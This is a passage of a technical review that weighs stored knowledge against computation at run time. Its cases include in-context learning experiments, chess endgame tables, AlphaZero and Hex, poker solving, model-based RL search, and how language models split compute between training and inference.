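The toy model implies that more varied training should favour computation at run time. Researchers have tested a related prediction in small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They looked for in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. A network may do this by recognising a task from its training and recalling what it stored, or by applying a general method to the examples, which also works for new tasks. In-context learning need not involve search, so these experiments are more relevant to the split between stored knowledge and run-time computation than to mesa-optimizers.

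Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used tasks with a known best answer. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The network saw up to 16 examples, each made up of a point $x_j$ and a target $y_j=w\cdot x_j$ plus noise, and predicted each target from the examples before it. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks before training and varied the size of the set up to about a million. They compared the network with two formulas for estimating $w$:

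$$\hat w_{\text{stored}}=\sum_i p_i\,w_i,\qquad \hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

The stored formula averages the training tasks $w_i$, giving a larger weight $p_i$ to tasks that fit the examples better. It gives the lowest possible error on training tasks. Ridge regression fits $w$ directly to the examples, with a slight pull towards zero that depends on the noise variance $\sigma^2$. It needs no list of tasks and is the best formula for new tasks.

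With up to 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the stored formula and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks rose, the network behaved more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then trained on more examples of the same tasks and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Extra training made the network more like the stored formula below this threshold, but more like ridge regression above it, where the stored formula would still have given a lower training error.

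A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because it had less room to store them. Penalising large weights also lowered the threshold, but it hurt performance. The threshold roughly doubled when the numbers per task increased from 8 to 16, and again from 16 to 32. This growth is slow compared with the number of tasks needed to cover the space, which rises exponentially with the length of the list.

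These results match the direction of the toy model's prediction, but not what the model implies about larger budgets. In the toy model, extra training at a fixed $N$ always raises the share that comes from tuning, but Raventós and colleagues saw the opposite above the threshold.

### Stored labels and labels in context

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters from many alphabets, a task that either method could usually solve. The input was eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one, and the network had to supply the missing label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In most sequences, the character to be labelled also appeared three times among the labelled images, so the network could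 copy the label instead.

The researchers tested in-context learning with unfamiliar characters randomly labelled 0 or 1. They tested stored knowledge with familiar characters, leaving the character being tested out of the examples. As they raised the number of characters in training from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, in-context learning improved and stored knowledge got worse. Stored knowledge got worse only partly because the network saw each character less often. Even after the same number of exposures to each character, networks trained on 1,600 characters were much slower to store the labels.

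All of these characters were equally common, much as the toy model spreads its tuning evenly over all kinds of case. When Chan and colleagues made some characters much more common than others, with about the same skew as words in many natural languages, a single network could both store labels for the ten most common characters and learn new characters from context. It never memorised the rare ones. An uneven mix of cases thus allows a network to combine memorised answers with learning from context, which the toy model leaves out.

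Those networks trained for about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) extended training to up to 50 million steps in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. In-context learning appeared and then faded, while stored knowledge slowly improved and the training error kept falling. The task did not force this change, because copying from the examples would have solved every training sequence. Training on more characters slowed the decline, but making the networks deeper did not consistently help. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline.

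The toy model explains part of this, because a larger training budget shifts the balance towards tuning. But in the toy model, search keeps its 50 bits no matter how long training continues, while in these networks in-context learning disappeared.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer network trained on 12,800 characters, with two labelled examples in each sequence. In this network, a hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning. By the end of training, the network used stored knowledge to decide which of the two labels in the sequence belonged to the new image, and ignored which example carried that label. It scored 98.7 percent when the right label was present but attached to the wrong image, where guessing would give 50 percent, and did barely better than chance when the right label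 was absent.

The hybrid and in-context learning also used some of the same parts of the network. The second layer stayed almost the same during the switch, and only the first layer changed its role. In-context learning appeared quickly only if the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time. The toy model gives tuning and search ability separate shares of the budget, but in this network some of the training served both. In-context learning also persisted instead of declining when the researchers used the same image of a character in the examples and the question.

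### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, account for the effects of variety and of longer training in one formula. They describe a network as a blend of two predictors. A memorising predictor knows the training tasks, and a generalising predictor knows only the wider distribution that those tasks came from. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

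$$\eta=\gamma s^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $s$ is the amount of training, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's error is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data for each. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

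Early in training, $s$ is small, so the simpler, generalising predictor has the advantage. As training continues, the memorising predictor's lower error matters more and can eventually outweigh its extra complexity. Adding tasks delays this because the memorising predictor has more to store. The delay grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

With three fitted constants, the blend closely reproduced the networks' predictions. The average $R^2$ was 0.97 for linear regression, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for predicting which balls would be drawn from an urn. In a classification task, the blend's predictions matched the network's 92 percent of the time. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represents as a smaller penalty on complexity.

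The formula's prediction for highly varied training conflicts with the results of Raventós and colleagues. It implies that networks drift towards memorising as long as memorising gives even slightly lower error, and Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift of this kind. Raventós and colleagues found that networks above the threshold moved only towards the general method, even when they trained a small network four times as long.

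Two thresholds in the number of training patterns may explain this. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With few chains, the network memorised them. Above a first threshold, the circuit for the general method formed before the one for memorising, so the network generalised for a while before it memorised. That period grew steeply as the number of chains approached a second threshold. Beyond that, the evidence suggests that the network keeps generalising indefinitely, because it cannot reliably store and retrieve so many chains. If so, a slow drift and a lasting change are both possible, depending on the network's capacity.

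Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate from the data alone when each solution should appear. In their model, a document is a random string of tokens about one of $D$ topics, and each topic is a list of $K$ token probabilities. Storing all the topics means learning about $DK$ numbers, and a network needs more than about that many training tokens to do it. The in-context solution uses no stored topics. After $t$ tokens, of which $C_a$ were token $a$, it gives token $a$ the probability

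$$\frac{C_a+1}{t+K}$$

of coming next. The data needed to learn this counting rule depends on the vocabulary and the document length, but not on the number of topics. With a vocabulary of 32 and 512 topics, stored knowledge takes over at around 16,000 training tokens. With ten times as many topics it takes over at around 160,000, while the counting rule becomes available at the same point as before. Small transformers followed both predictions without any fitted constants.

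This supports the assumption in the toy model that $f$ does not depend on $N$, at least for a method as simple as counting. The stored solution needs a fixed amount of training for each topic, like the tuning that Hubinger and colleagues divide among $N$ kinds of case. But it has an advantage at run time, because a network that has stored the topics only has to identify which one a text comes from, and the number of tokens needed grows with the logarithm of $D$. Estimating an unfamiliar topic takes a number of tokens comparable to the size of the whole vocabulary. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the stored solution must eventually replace the general method as the data grows, unless something limits the network's size or training.

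Variety also helped in two other studies. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on new tasks rose during training when there were 10 training tasks and fell steadily when there were 100. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reproduces an earlier finding that a network learns much faster from a mixture of function types, such as linear and quadratic regression, than from each type alone. If this finding holds, variety can reduce the compute needed to build a general method as well as make the method more useful, and $f$ may sometimes fall as $N$ rises.

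### Language models against an exact standard

The researchers could count the tasks in these experiments. As Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have no agreed way to count the tasks in the text that large language models train on, so their threshold doesn't provide a figure for these models. Researchers can still measure how well the finished models learn from examples.

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) built a standard for this from a tiny programming language with five instructions. They enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and gave shorter ones more weight. This let them calculate exactly how probable each answer to a new input was, given any set of example inputs and outputs. They tested 105 configurations of language models, from open models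 with 0.8 billion parameters to GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.

The best models answered up to 92 percent of the questions correctly, but the average after eight examples was 62 percent. The exact calculation reached 98 percent after four examples. On the tasks it solved, a typical model needed about two and a half times as many examples as the calculation. Among models with answer-level records, 41 percent of wrong answers were copies of an output from the examples.

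Ozelim and Zenil could read the next-token probabilities of 46 models. For 45 of them, these probabilities were further from the exact ones than the probabilities from a source that types 0, 1 or "end" at random. Larger models gave more correct answers, but their probabilities were not detectably closer to the exact ones.

That comparison makes the models look worse than it should. The prompts stated that a fixed program had produced the outputs but didn't describe the language or the preference for short programs, so a model could reason well from different starting assumptions and still score badly. Ozelim and Zenil also chose tasks to balance output length and difficulty, which made outputs with low probability under the standard more common. When a model had to continue a partly revealed output, the standard predicted the next token worse than random typing did, with an average loss of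 2.65 bits against 1.59. Most of the models' distance from the standard on these tasks came from different predictions of when the output would end. With that difference excluded, 69 of 80 runs were still further from the standard than random typing was, but the gap was much smaller.

The models were also less stable than the exact calculation as examples accumulated. An ideal reasoner can abandon a right answer for a while if a wrong hypothesis still fits the evidence. The exact calculation lost a right answer 46 times and gained one 406 times, and it always recovered by the last example. Across 98 complete runs, the models lost a right answer 6,545 times and gained one 13,702 times. After the eighth example, they gave wrong answers to 24 percent of the tasks they had solved at some point.

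## How do training and search trade off in games and control?

### When the whole policy fits in storage

Chess programs can store a complete policy for positions with only a few pieces left. An endgame table lists every legal position with a given number of pieces and gives its result under perfect play. A program generates the table by working backwards from checkmate. It marks the positions where one side is mated, then the positions from which the other side can force one of those, and so on. Any position left unmarked is a draw. During a game, a chess program looks up the position that each legal move would lead to and picks the move with the best result.

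In 2018 the chess site Lichess announced a complete set of endgame tables for positions with up to seven pieces. According to its announcement, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, there are 423,836,835,667,331 seven-piece positions and the tables take up 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. In one of these positions, the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before the winning capture, far deeper than a program could search during a game.

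There are about $3.8\times10^{16}$ positions with eight pieces, some 90 times as many as with seven. At 0.35 bits each, they would need about 1.7 petabytes. Ronald de Man, who wrote the generator for the seven-piece tables, posted a similar estimate in 2026 as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, putting the total at 1.5 to 2 petabytes. He had written a new generator that could produce each of the largest tables in a few weeks on a powerful desktop computer. The calculation therefore looked feasible, but nobody had volunteered to store the results. For now, complete tables are practical only up to seven pieces.

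A partial table can still be useful. Lichess' *Op1* covers eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. Neither pawn can promote until someone makes a capture, so these positions lead only to one another or to endings the seven-piece tables already cover. They make up 1.3 percent of eight-piece positions but about half of those players reach in practice. This is the kind of cache Ginsberg was willing to accept in the dispute over universal plans. But chess starts with 32 pieces, so a program needs another method for most of its moves.

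### Turning search results into training targets

The Go program AlphaGo Zero combined a trained network with search, and its successor AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the method. The network takes a board position $s$ and returns a probability for each move, $p$, and an estimate $v$ of who will win. The program then explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

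$$Q(s,a)+U(s,a),\qquad U(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the network assigned to the move, $N$ is the number of simulations that have followed it, and $Q$ is the average of the network's evaluations of the positions they reached. Early simulations tend to follow moves with a high $P$. As a move's $N$ rises, its $U$ shrinks, and the search switches to other moves unless the move's $Q$ is high. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position once, and the program updates $Q$ for each move along the path.

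After 1,600 simulations, the program turns the counts into probabilities $\pi$, which usually favour stronger moves than $p$ does. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B 10 percent, but the search follows A 300 times and B 1,200 times. If the program uses the counts in direct proportion, B's new probability is 75 percent and A's is about 19 percent. Training moves the network towards these figures by reducing

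$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on who won the game. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third penalises large weights $\theta$. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which provide better targets. Starting from random play, AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, a holder of 18 international titles.

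This training is a form of distillation, since the network learns to produce directly what a slower search found. The network also lets the program search more selectively. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won a chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, while examining about 80,000 positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish.

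### The exchange rate in Hex

Jones used AlphaZero's method on the board game Hex to measure how much training can replace a given amount of search. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. A larger board makes the game harder. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using networks that ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots played about 700 million matches. Jones used the results to give each snapshot an Elo rating, with perfect play set at zero. The difference between two players' ratings predicts each one's chance of winning.

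In Hex, with the search fixed at 64 nodes, or positions in the tree, ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo until play was nearly perfect. A model with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. The odds are the same in a simpler game where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that Hex might work similarly, with each model choosing from a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, but treats the matching odds as a coincidence until someone tests other games. Each one-step increase in board size, such as from 7×7 to 8×8, multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

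Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes for models trained on the 9×9 board. Ten times more training replaced about 15 times more search, down to a minimum of one node. Since 15 is about $10^{1.18}$, the search compute $S$ needed for a given rating falls with training compute $T$ roughly as

$$S\propto T^{-1.18},$$

so doubling the training cuts the search by a factor of about 2.3.

These ratios compare very different amounts of compute. Jones found that a network with 500,000 weights, which takes about 500,000 operations per forward pass, was enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board. Suppose a developer increases its training from $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ operations and cuts its search from 512 nodes to 34. The extra training takes $9\times10^{15}$ operations and saves about $2.4\times10^{8}$ per move, so the savings equal the extra training after about 38 million moves, or roughly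 a million full-length games. This difference in scale fits both Jones's explanation and Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, in which search handles a single case while training has to handle all of them.

The figure of 15 comes from one board size in one game, and it averages over positions that may differ greatly. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied individual positions in AlphaZero agents' games. In Connect Four, the most common positions come early, when there are many possible continuations and an exact solver takes longest. The networks were nevertheless most accurate on these positions. Their errors grew on rarer positions, even though the solver's time fell exponentially. Training was therefore most effective where search would have taken the most compute, so the two can complement each other as well as substitute for each other.

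Whether a larger network plays better depends on which positions are common. In checkers and the board game Oware, many games converge on a small set of endings, so some late positions are among the most frequent. Larger networks became more accurate on late positions but less accurate on the more important early ones, and beyond a certain size their playing strength fell.

### How strong play is without search

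After training, researchers can turn the search off to measure how well the network plays alone. Silver and colleagues did this with a larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days. Choosing the network's most probable move gave an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program, with five seconds per move, reached 5,185. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about three quarters of their games, so with a lead of 2,130 points the full program would almost never lose to the network alone. Yet the network alone was nearly as strong as the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui and was rated 3,144 with search running on 176 graphics processors.

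Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to train a chess network to play without search. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor thread 8,864 days. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict the scores. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score.

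The largest network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in its training data. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, in which the searches for AlphaZero and its open-source relative Leela Chess Zero used 400 simulations per move. The tournament produced the following Elo ratings.

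| Program | Move probabilities only | Move or position values only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | – | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | – | – | 2,711 |

The transformer's rating was about 400 points below that of the Stockfish setting that provided its training scores. Increasing its size from 9 million to 136 million weights raised its rating by 234 points, but doubling it from there added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may take better architectures or training methods, not just larger networks. The programs differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than those within a row.

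Playing without search can still take a lot of compute. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, and the transformer reads 79 tokens for each one. At two operations per weight per token, choosing a move takes about $1.3\times10^{12}$ operations. Ruoss and colleagues set efficiency aside because they wanted to know whether a learned function could match search at all.

A trained network can sometimes recognise what search would struggle to find. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the team behind Leela Chess Zero, gives the example of a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Searching deeper finds no breakthrough, but a search of limited depth cannot rule out one just beyond its limit. The team's network found the only move that held the draw and evaluated the position correctly.

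### Solving the part of a poker game that the players reach

In chess and Go, a program can search from the current position and ignore the rest of the game. In poker, players cannot see each other's cards, and the best strategy in one situation can depend on payoffs in situations that never arise. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built the poker program Libratus, illustrate this with a coin game. Only the first player sees whether the coin landed heads or tails. That player can either stop, earning 0.50 on heads and losing 0.50 on tails, or make the second player guess how the coin landed. The first player loses 1 if the guess is correct and earns 1 if it is wrong.

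If the second player guesses heads with probability $q$, continuing is worth $1-2q$ to the first player on heads and $2q-1$ on tails. When $q=1/4$, these values are 0.50 and −0.50, the same as for stopping, and the first player breaks even on average. With any other $q$, the first player can do better. At $q=1/2$, for example, the first player can stop on heads and continue on tails, for an average gain of 0.25. If the payoffs for stopping were swapped, the best $q$ would be 3/4, so the second player cannot work out how to guess by looking only at the guessing stage.

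Poker programs prepare a strategy for the whole game and refine it during play. Before the match, Libratus computed a "blueprint", a simplified strategy that treated similar hands alike and allowed only certain bet sizes. In the later betting rounds, it solved the remaining part of the game, called a subgame, in much more detail. The blueprint provided the probability of each hidden hand and the amount the opponent could expect to win with it.

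For every hand the opponent might hold, the new solution must not make reaching the subgame more profitable for the opponent than it was under the blueprint. In the coin game, the payoffs for stopping set these limits, and only $q=1/4$ satisfies both. Without these limits, a more detailed solution can leave the program easier to exploit than the rough blueprint did. In January 2017 Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. DeepStack, from the same period, did more of its work during play, solving a new subgame at every decision and using a trained network to estimate the value of play beyond a certain depth.

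### When search makes a controller worse

Programs that control robots or manage traffic face a similar choice between acting on a learned policy and searching first. In *Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning requires Inference Strategies*, Chalumeau, Rajaonarivonivelomanantsoa and colleagues (2025) studied 17 tasks in which several agents had to cooperate. They trained policies until further training brought no improvement, then allowed 30 seconds to make many attempts at each new problem and keep the best. This improved performance by 45 percent on average, and by 126 percent on one task, over the best previous results from a single attempt. The exchange rate between training and search in Hex could not apply here, because more training of the same kind would not have replaced any search. The method needs a simulator that can score each attempt before anyone acts on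 it, and search is most reliable when such scores are accurate.

A program without a simulator has to learn its own model of what its actions will do. Many researchers had assumed that errors in such models were the main obstacle to search. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that search can fail even with a perfect model. Imagine a chain of positions with $A$ possible actions at each one. One action leads forward to an eventual reward, and all the others lead to a dead end. If a program tries $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions, it finds one that avoids the dead end with probability

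$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m.$$

If a program samples 1,000 action sequences uniformly at random, with 10 actions available at each step, the probability that it samples a particular sequence is 0.63 for sequences of three actions but only about $10^{-7}$ for sequences of ten. A program that knew the true value of each position could choose the right action immediately.

Practical systems search only a few steps ahead and use a learned value function to estimate what happens afterwards. Chang and colleagues added a three-step search to MR.Q, a program that normally acts directly on its learned policy. Its score for a sequence was

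$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2r_2+\gamma^3Q,$$

where each $r$ is a predicted reward, $Q$ is the estimated value of everything later, and $\gamma$ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight. The search made MR.Q worse on most tasks. The same search helped TD-MPC2, a similar program whose model was about equally accurate.

Chang and colleagues traced the problem to $Q$. The program now collected its training data by searching, but still trained $Q$ to estimate the value of actions chosen by the policy network. Since those actions were missing from the data, some of the estimates were far too high. Search then made the problem worse by favoring sequences with inflated estimates. To correct this, they trained 10 value functions and always used the lowest estimate. The table shows average scores after a million steps of training; higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

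| Benchmark | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | With search and the lowest of 10 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, no hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The remedy improved most over the original program on the humanoid robots with hands. On the Control Suite, the program without search still scored slightly higher and used much less computation per action.

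### Problems that need computation at run time

A policy that computes too little cannot solve some problems, however well its developers train it. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for policies written as programs of limited length. Let $t(n)$ be a time limit for inputs of length $n$, and let $g(n)$ be a limit that grows more slowly than $t(n)/\log t(n)$. Then there is a task whose best policy runs in time proportional to $t(n)$, while every policy limited to $g(n)$ does arbitrarily worse. The cap on program length matters because a longer program could store more of the answers, as an endgame table does. They also prove that a policy with too little time can be perfect on its training tasks and still fail on longer ones.

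The proofs show that such tasks exist, but not how common they are. Ghugare and colleagues therefore tested a network that applies the same block of weights repeatedly, so it can compute for longer without adding weights. On 31 tasks, more repetitions generally improved performance. One task was a puzzle on a 4×5 grid of lights, where pressing a switch also flips its neighbours. With 10 repetitions, the network solved 72 percent of the puzzles. An ordinary network with about as many weights solved 2 percent, and a deeper one with about five times as many solved less than 1 percent. The deeper network also used about twice as much compute as the repeating one, so the kind of computation mattered as well as the amount.

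Extra computation might help by leading an agent to gather better experience during training. To test this, the researchers used data from an agent with only one repetition to train a network with five. The network performed far better than the agent, which suggests that most of the benefit came from being able to compute a better policy.

The benefit also varied within a task. When an agent had to carry boxes to their targets, extra repetitions helped most in the first half of an episode and barely helped once most of the boxes were in place. Ghugare and colleagues used the same number of repetitions throughout, but suggested adjusting it to the difficulty of each decision. *Looped Actor* (2026) proves that, on some families of tasks, such adjustment can reduce compute by an arbitrarily large factor compared with any equally good policy that has a fixed running time and the same limit on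 program length. Suppose 99 percent of situations need one unit of computation and the rest need 1,000. A policy with a fixed running time must use 1,000 units every time to get the hard cases right, while one that stops early on the easy cases averages about 11.

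## How much training can reasoning replace in a language model?

A language model can spend more compute on a question by writing a longer chain of thought, making several attempts and choosing one, or revising its answer. Most questions have no simple rule that determines whether an attempt succeeded, so extra attempts help only if there is a way to recognise the good ones.

A model has to learn to make good use of a longer chain of thought. Developers train "reasoning" models to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers. OpenAI released the first such model in late 2024. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that on some mathematics and science tests, a similar model without this reasoning ability would have needed ten times more training compute to do as well.

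Repeated sampling works because a model picks its tokens partly at random, so its attempts differ. If each attempt is right with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, at least one of $k$ attempts is right with probability

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

When each attempt has a probability $p$ of 0.05 of being right, a batch of 50 attempts contains a right answer 92 percent of the time. The system then has to select an answer by running tests, taking the most common answer, or scoring the answers with a reward model (also called a verifier). *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) cites OpenAI's report on its o1 model, in which generating 64 answers per problem raised the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 74.4 to 83.3 percent.

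In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared sampling, search and revision on 500 competition mathematics problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. Their verifier scored every step of a solution, which made it possible to search through partial solutions. In beam search, the model writes several possible first steps, the search keeps those with the highest scores, and the model writes several continuations of each. Beam search did better than choosing among complete answers when the budget was small, but often did worse when it was large, probably because it found steps that the verifier scored too highly. Some of the resulting solutions were repetitive, and others stopped after one or two steps.

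To teach the model to revise its answers, Snell and colleagues trained it on sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one. The model improved on average with each revision, but it also changed about 38 percent of its right answers back into wrong ones. The researchers therefore used a verifier or a vote to choose from the whole sequence instead of taking the last answer. One long sequence of revisions worked best for easy questions, while a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best for hard ones. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they could match ordinary repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, such as 64 answers instead of 256.

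### The first exchange rates

Villalobos and Atkinson published an early set of estimates in 2023, which Epoch AI reproduces in its article on allocating compute. Their rule of thumb was that each technique could reduce either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten, while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. The exchange rate depended heavily on how easy answers were to check. Repeated sampling could make up for 10 times less training compute with about 28 times more inference compute when answers were hard to check, and for 1,000 times less with a million times more when they were easy to check.

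Snell and colleagues tested the exchange directly. They compared their model with one that had about 14 times as many weights, and assumed that both had trained on the same number of tokens. Suppose the small model takes $X$ FLOP to train and $Y$ FLOP to run over its lifetime. A model $M$ times larger takes $M(X+Y)$. The small model can use the same total if it multiplies its inference compute by $m$, where

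$$X+mY=M(X+Y),\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=M+(M-1)\frac{X}{Y}.$$

Since training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, $X/Y$ is $3/R$, where $R$ is the number of inference tokens per training token. The small model can multiply its inference compute by 258 at $R=0.16$, by 63 at $R=0.79$, and by only 16 at $R=22$.

Extra inference compute generally beat the larger model when questions were easy or moderately difficult, or when the developers expected little use. For hard questions, or with heavy use, the larger model was usually better. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no way of using inference compute helped much.

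The comparison favoured the small model in two ways. The larger model answered each question once, with no extra compute. Snell and colleagues also sorted the questions by difficulty using 2,048 sampled answers to each, and did not count the compute this took.

The following year, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported a more extreme case. A Llama model with 3 billion weights, using a search method suited to each problem, outscored one with 405 billion on two mathematics benchmarks. The small models in the study reduced total compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The benchmark problems have short, definite answers, so selecting the best of several candidates is easier than it would be for essays or advice.

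Newer work has replaced these estimates with scaling laws that include repeated sampling from the start, and with comparisons between released reasoning models. Both are easier to interpret with a formula for the split between training and inference that uses the least compute.

### The cheapest split

Suppose that performance depends only on $T\cdot I^b$, where $T$ is training compute, $I$ is inference compute over the model's lifetime, and $b$ measures how much inference contributes relative to training. Multiplying $I$ by 10 then has the same effect as multiplying $T$ by $10^b$. To reach a given level of performance, a developer has to make $T\cdot I^b$ equal to some constant $P$. Substituting $T=PI^{-b}$ into the total gives

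$$T+I=PI^{-b}+I.$$

The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

$$-bPI^{-b-1}+1=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{bT}{I}=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad I=bT.$$

Training should get a share $1/(1+b)$ of all compute, and inference should get the rest. With $b=1$, each gets half. Jones's exchange rate for Hex corresponds to $b\approx0.85$, which would give inference 46 percent.

Epoch AI uses the same rule of thumb, from Villalobos and Atkinson, to argue for splitting compute roughly equally between training and inference. Its article assumes that increasing training compute by some factor lets a laboratory cut inference compute by the same factor without changing performance. For example, a laboratory that uses 1 zettaFLOP ($10^{21}$ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference could use 10 for each instead, which reduces the total from 101 to 20.

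Small departures from the best split hardly matter. Using 14.1 zettaFLOP for training and 7.1 for inference, a ratio of two to one, would raise the total by only 6 percent. This makes the argument for a roughly equal split fairly robust. The best split would use at least ten times as much of one kind of compute as the other only if $b$ were at least 10 or at most 0.1, and Epoch AI found no evidence for values that extreme. The rate also needs to hold only near the laboratory's current position. As a rough check, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year at the time. Training takes three times as much compute per token as generation, so training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as generating 30 trillion.

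The formula for the split does not include the number of queries. Since $I$ covers the model's whole lifetime, more queries mean less compute for each. For example, with $b=1$, a model with 100 billion weights and $10^{24}$ FLOP of training also has $10^{24}$ FLOP for inference. Ignoring attention, that allows 5,000 tokens per query for a billion queries, but only 50 per query for 100 billion.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the number of queries explicit. It approximates accuracy as

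$$1-\exp\!\left(-a\,C_{\text{train}}^{\alpha}\,C_{\text{test}}^{\beta}\right),$$

where $C_{\text{test}}$ is the compute for one query, and sets the total cost at $C_{\text{train}}+nC_{\text{test}}$ for $n$ queries. Because training helps with every query, the guide recommends more inference compute when there are few queries and the stakes are high. Maximising its formula under a fixed budget nevertheless gives training the share $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ whatever $n$ is. With fewer queries, each one simply gets a larger part of the inference share.

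The rule also explains why the larger model did better under heavy use in Snell and colleagues' comparison. At $R=22$, the small model's inference takes about seven times as much compute as its training, so the next FLOP should usually go to training. At $R=0.16$, training takes about 19 times as much compute as inference, so the next FLOP should usually go to inference.

### Training a model that will make many attempts

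Snell and colleagues started from finished models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues asked how developers should train a model if they already know that it will make repeated attempts. In April 2026 they published a "Train-to-Test" scaling law in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. It predicts the average of $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$ over a set of questions, a loss that falls as success becomes more likely:

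$$L(N,D,k)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+\frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $k$ the number of attempts. The last three terms are the losses from too small a model, too little data, and too few attempts. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of all three, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to trained models.

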